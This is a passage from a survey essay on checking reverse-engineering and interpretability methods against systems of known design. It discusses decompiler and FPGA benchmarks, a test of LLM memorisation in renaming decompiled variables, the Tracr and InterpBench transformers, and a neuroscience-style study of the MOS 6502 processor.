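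How many tests are enough depends on the purpose. Descriptions that fit every result so far may still give different predictions for unfamiliar prompts, which matters to an auditor who cites a mechanism as a reason to trust a model on those prompts. It is useful to keep track of all the descriptions that still fit, because a case where their predictions differ is a good choice for the next experiment.

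## Can methods be checked on systems whose design is known?

When several descriptions fit a network equally well, a researcher may not be able to tell which one is right. One way around this is to test the method on a system whose design is already known. Decompiler researchers routinely compile a program, hide the source code from the decompiler, and compare its output with the original. Hardware researchers do the same with open chip designs, as in the tests of LOCA. A method that finds the known answer deserves more trust where the answer is unknown, but only if the test case resembles the real one and the method had no other way to get the answer.

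### What decompiler benchmarks score

Abusabha and Hwang reviewed 66 decompilation studies and counted the kinds of test program they used. Many studies used more than one kind.

| Test programs | Studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Coreutils, a set of standard command-line tools | 24 | Similar coding style and libraries throughout |
| Other open-source utilities | 37 | Repeated use of a few software families |
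| Code collected from public repositories | 16 | Different filtering in each study |
| Malware | 15 | Samples are hard to obtain and share |
| Randomly generated programs | 13 | May not resemble real code |
| Programming-contest solutions | 7 | Few links to other software |

With the source code available, researchers can score properties that they couldn't measure by running the binary, such as the share of variables given the right type or the original name. They can also judge the structure of the recovered code more fairly. The evaluation of one decompiler, Phoenix, counted `goto` statements, assuming that fewer is better. The evaluation of a later system, SAILR, measured how far the recovered control flow differed from the source's, which avoids rewarding a decompiler for removing a `goto` that the programmer wrote.

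Even with the original source code, testers can't always tell whether a recovered variable is correct, because they also need to know which machine code it came from. Compilers can record this as debug information, but Abusabha and Hwang note that the record is often incomplete or inaccurate for optimised binaries. If the compiler merged two variables into one, there may be no single right answer.

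### Perfect scores on tiny designs

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that users can rewire by loading a configuration file called a bitstream. Manufacturers rarely disclose which bits control which parts. To find out, researchers create a design with the manufacturer's software, change one element, and see which bits change. They then test their account of the format by using it to recover a known design from its bitstream.

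Karadağ and colleagues list 16 such studies, and ten of them claim or imply 100% accuracy without qualification. Some of the test designs were very small:

| Test design | Claimed accuracy |
|---|---|
| One full adder, which adds three bits | 100% (implied) |
| A 3-bit adder | 100% |
| A 16-bit shift register | 100% |
| A JPEG encoder and signal-processing algorithms | 91–97% of logic, 89–96% of wiring |

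One study claimed 100% accuracy on designs that included a complete 8051 processor core, so accuracy doesn't always fall as designs get larger. A 3-bit adder uses only a handful of a chip's thousands of logic elements. Even if a tester proved the recovered adder correct by trying all 64 inputs, the account of the bitstream format could still be wrong about every element the adder doesn't use. An unused element can also look the same in the bitstream as one left at its default setting. Karadağ and colleagues recommend testing on varied designs and reporting how much of the bitstream the method has explained.

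They also tried to reproduce published results in hardware reverse engineering. The 187 papers in their survey came with 30 separate published tools and datasets, five of which were no longer accessible. All 20 of the available tools ran, though 14 needed adjustments first. Eighteen papers had results that could be tested, and the key results of seven were reproduced.

That is 4% of the 187 papers, but the rest weren't necessarily wrong. Most failed attempts lacked something needed for the evaluation, such as the chip images, the test netlists or the program that calculated the score, so outsiders can't tell whether those methods found the known answers. Similarly, about 48% of the decompilation studies that Abusabha and Hwang reviewed released no code, models or data.

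### Did the model recover the source or remember it?

Language models can also pass a test with a known answer by having seen the answer in training. This is a particular concern for variable names, because once they have been stripped from a binary, any correct name in the output was guessed or memorized. Many test functions are also textbook exercises, such as binary search, that appear all over the internet.

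*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones. Asjad wrote the new functions after finalising the analysis plan and kept them unpublished, so no model could have memorised them. The model received Ghidra's decompiled code for each function and rewrote it with descriptive names. Asjad then used a similarity score to measure how close those names were in meaning to the original names.

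| | Textbook functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (Claude's names scored against the wrong functions) | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| Claude's names | 0.367 | 0.309 |
| Synonyms that a person judged acceptable | 0.428 | 0.435 |

Claude scored just over a third of the way from chance to acceptable synonyms on the new functions, and nearly two thirds of the way on the textbook functions, as one would expect if it remembered some of them. A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, also did better on the textbook functions. But the two sets contain different functions, and the comparison Asjad had planned in advance was inconclusive.

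Asjad then damaged the input to see what the names depended on. Ghidra uses placeholders such as `local_c`, and a reader can follow a variable by looking for the same placeholder. Asjad replaced each occurrence at random, so `local_c = local_c + 1` could become `cVar1 = FUN_00101169 + 1`. On the new functions, this changed the gain from Claude's renaming by only −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to +0.030. Asjad made 12 comparisons of this kind, covering both models, both sets of functions and three ways of removing information, and none showed a detectable effect. The output stayed about as readable as before, so its readability would not warn a reader that the input had been damaged.

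These results do not prove memorisation. Scrambling left the operations, constants and loops intact, and these may be enough to suggest a name. Claude still chose `vowel_count` for a scrambled function that counts vowels, perhaps because the code compared characters with vowels. Some names are also easy to guess from convention, such as `i` for a loop counter. Asjad acknowledges that the experiment confirmed none of its preregistered hypotheses and could have missed effects smaller than 0.056, which is more than a quarter of the distance from chance to acceptable synonyms. Even so, an analyst who reads `running_total` in such output shouldn't assume that the model traced a running total through the code.

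Unpublished test cases are the strongest safeguard against recall. Hiding names, as LOCA does, makes a design harder to recognise, though a famous design may be recognisable from its structure alone. A tester can also alter a published design, for example by changing a constant in a checksum. An answer based on the original design will then be wrong, and an equivalence check can catch the error.

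Recalling a known design does not invalidate a proof that the recovered RTL matches the netlist, but a high success rate on famous designs would be a poor guide to how well the method will work on an unknown chip. No such proof is possible for names and comments, because no check against the binary can confirm them.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Trained networks have no source code to hold back, so interpretability researchers build networks that do. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a program into the parameters of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, the family of languages with select and aggregate operations into which Huang and colleagues translated trained transformers. This example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

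```
is_x   = (token == "x")
so_far = select(position, position, <=)
answer = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the text `x a c x`, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the text length are limited.
3. It converts each operation into a network component. Here the test for "x" becomes a feed-forward block, and select and aggregate together become an attention head.
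4. It assigns the components to layers so that each result is ready before another component needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.
6. It writes out the parameters.

The compiled network stores 14 numbers for each token. Twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x`, and one holds the answer. A researcher can therefore check whether an interpretability method finds the right variables in the right places.

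Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to generate many pairs of programs and networks, then trained a model to recover the program from the parameters. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the originals. This is close to how researchers train and test neural decompilers for software. But all the networks came from one compiler with a very regular style, so the result provides little evidence about networks with learned parameters.

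Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer numbers. The example network still worked well with 6 numbers instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its internal activity no longer matched the original's. The original marked each token's target position by setting one entry in a list to 1, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. Training the compression had changed part of the mechanism that was supposed to be known.

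### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers that look like ordinary networks but were forced during training to keep a chosen mechanism. Eighty-five implement circuits from Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of the circuit for GPT-2's name task.

Before training, they choose which part of the new network will represent each variable in the known circuit. Training then penalises three kinds of error. In each case, b is the original input and s is another input that supplies replacement activity.

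| What happens during the run | What the network should output |
|---|---|
| Nothing is replaced | The right answer for b |
| A circuit part takes its activity from s | Whatever the known circuit outputs after the same swap |
| A part outside the circuit takes its activity from s | The right answer for b |

Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty to an earlier method. To see why it matters, suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The part in the circuit supplies 3x + 2, two parts outside it supply x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. The extra parts cancel, so the network passes the first two checks. But when x is 1, swapping the activity of the part that supplies x for its activity on an input of 4 raises the output from 5 to 8, which the third check detects. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until the networks passed all the swaps in a validation set.

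They then ran five circuit discovery methods on these 16 networks. Each method ranked each network's edges by how likely they were to belong to the circuit. A method's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The best method was ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and discards those with little effect. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates these effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Its basic version did poorly, but a version that averages gradients at several points between two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits people found by hand, did not establish which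 of the two was better.

The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap worked. Such small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on other networks.

The known circuits are also less certain than a program's source code. Patching or averaging the parts outside them had little effect, as intended, but setting those parts to zero (zero ablation) changed some outputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The benchmark may also favour discovery methods that use patching, because training used patching to impose the circuits.

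More recently, Sun and Toneva used compiled programs to test their method for deciding whether two networks share an algorithm. They translated Tracr's output into transformers whose parameters are distributed like those of trained transformers. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and Sun and Toneva could interpret that score only because they knew which algorithm each network used.

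### Are these networks too unlike trained ones?

Success on an artificial network may not carry over to a real one. Most of the parameters in a Tracr network are zero, and each variable is stored in its own place, whereas trained networks often store many features in overlapping patterns of activity. A method could do well just by exploiting this simpler structure. Lindner and colleagues agree, and call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

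Gupta and colleagues reply that their own networks are much closer to trained ones. In the example they show, the parameters have nearly the same distribution as those of a network trained normally on the same task. In three kinds of network, they also removed the parts that ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Across 11 tasks, the accuracy of InterpBench networks was closer to that of normally trained networks than the accuracy of Tracr networks was.

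This evidence covers only the size of the parameters and the response to one discovery method, so it doesn't show that the networks are organised like ordinarily trained ones. They probably have fewer backup routes, because a route that restored the original answer after a swap would violate the second training condition, and training tends to remove such routes. Somani's language model and GPT-2 both showed this kind of redundancy, so a method could do well on InterpBench and still be misled by backup routes in other networks.

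Gupta and colleagues also argue that a method that fails on these small networks will not work on large language models. This is a reasonable presumption, but the small gradients could make a sound method fail, and sparse autoencoders are hard to test on networks with so few features. A failure is therefore good evidence against a method only if nothing peculiar to the test networks caused it.

### Studying a processor as if it were a brain

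Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that was not built as a test case. The 6502 and its near-identical variant, the 6507, ran early home computers and the Atari games console. Hardware enthusiasts had photographed the chip, recovered a netlist of its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulator accurate enough to run games. The simulator let Jonas and Kording record every transistor and remove any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

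Engineers have a good account of how this chip works, and none of the analyses recovered it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to control its registers (small stores for numbers) and its arithmetic unit.

| Analysis | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
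| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few strong relationships | The five transistors shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations between transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the whole group | The simple interactions that produced the pattern |
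| Average activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall and linked two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that followed the clock and the read–write signal | How the processor uses these signals to carry out instructions |

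The removal experiment is an ablation test, and it shows a weakness in the specificity measure that Barez and colleagues recommend. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would get a perfect specificity score if the comparison covered just these three games. That score would be misleading, because the transistor might do part of an addition that the other two games happen not to need.

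Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains differ greatly from processors, for example in having many types of cell and far more connections per cell. But they argued that most of these differences should make the processor easier to understand, and saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. They accepted that their experiments were crude. The simulations covered only the start-up of each game, with no player input, and a game involves many operations at once. Removing transistors while the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation might have been more informative. They tested standard methods and allowed that newer ones might do better.

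The study had no measure of understanding, so its overall verdict depends on the authors' judgement of what a satisfying account would contain. That verdict is hard to dispute for the supposed game-specific transistors, but it is less clearly right for the analysis that found the clock, because that analysis correctly identified one part of the design.

*Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an article from Stanford University's neuroscience institute, points out that an engineer can describe a processor's modules one by one and then use the wiring to combine them into a hierarchy, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether such a hierarchy could summarise it. A method that recovers a processor's design might therefore fail on a brain, because it could depend on the neat modules that human designers prefer.
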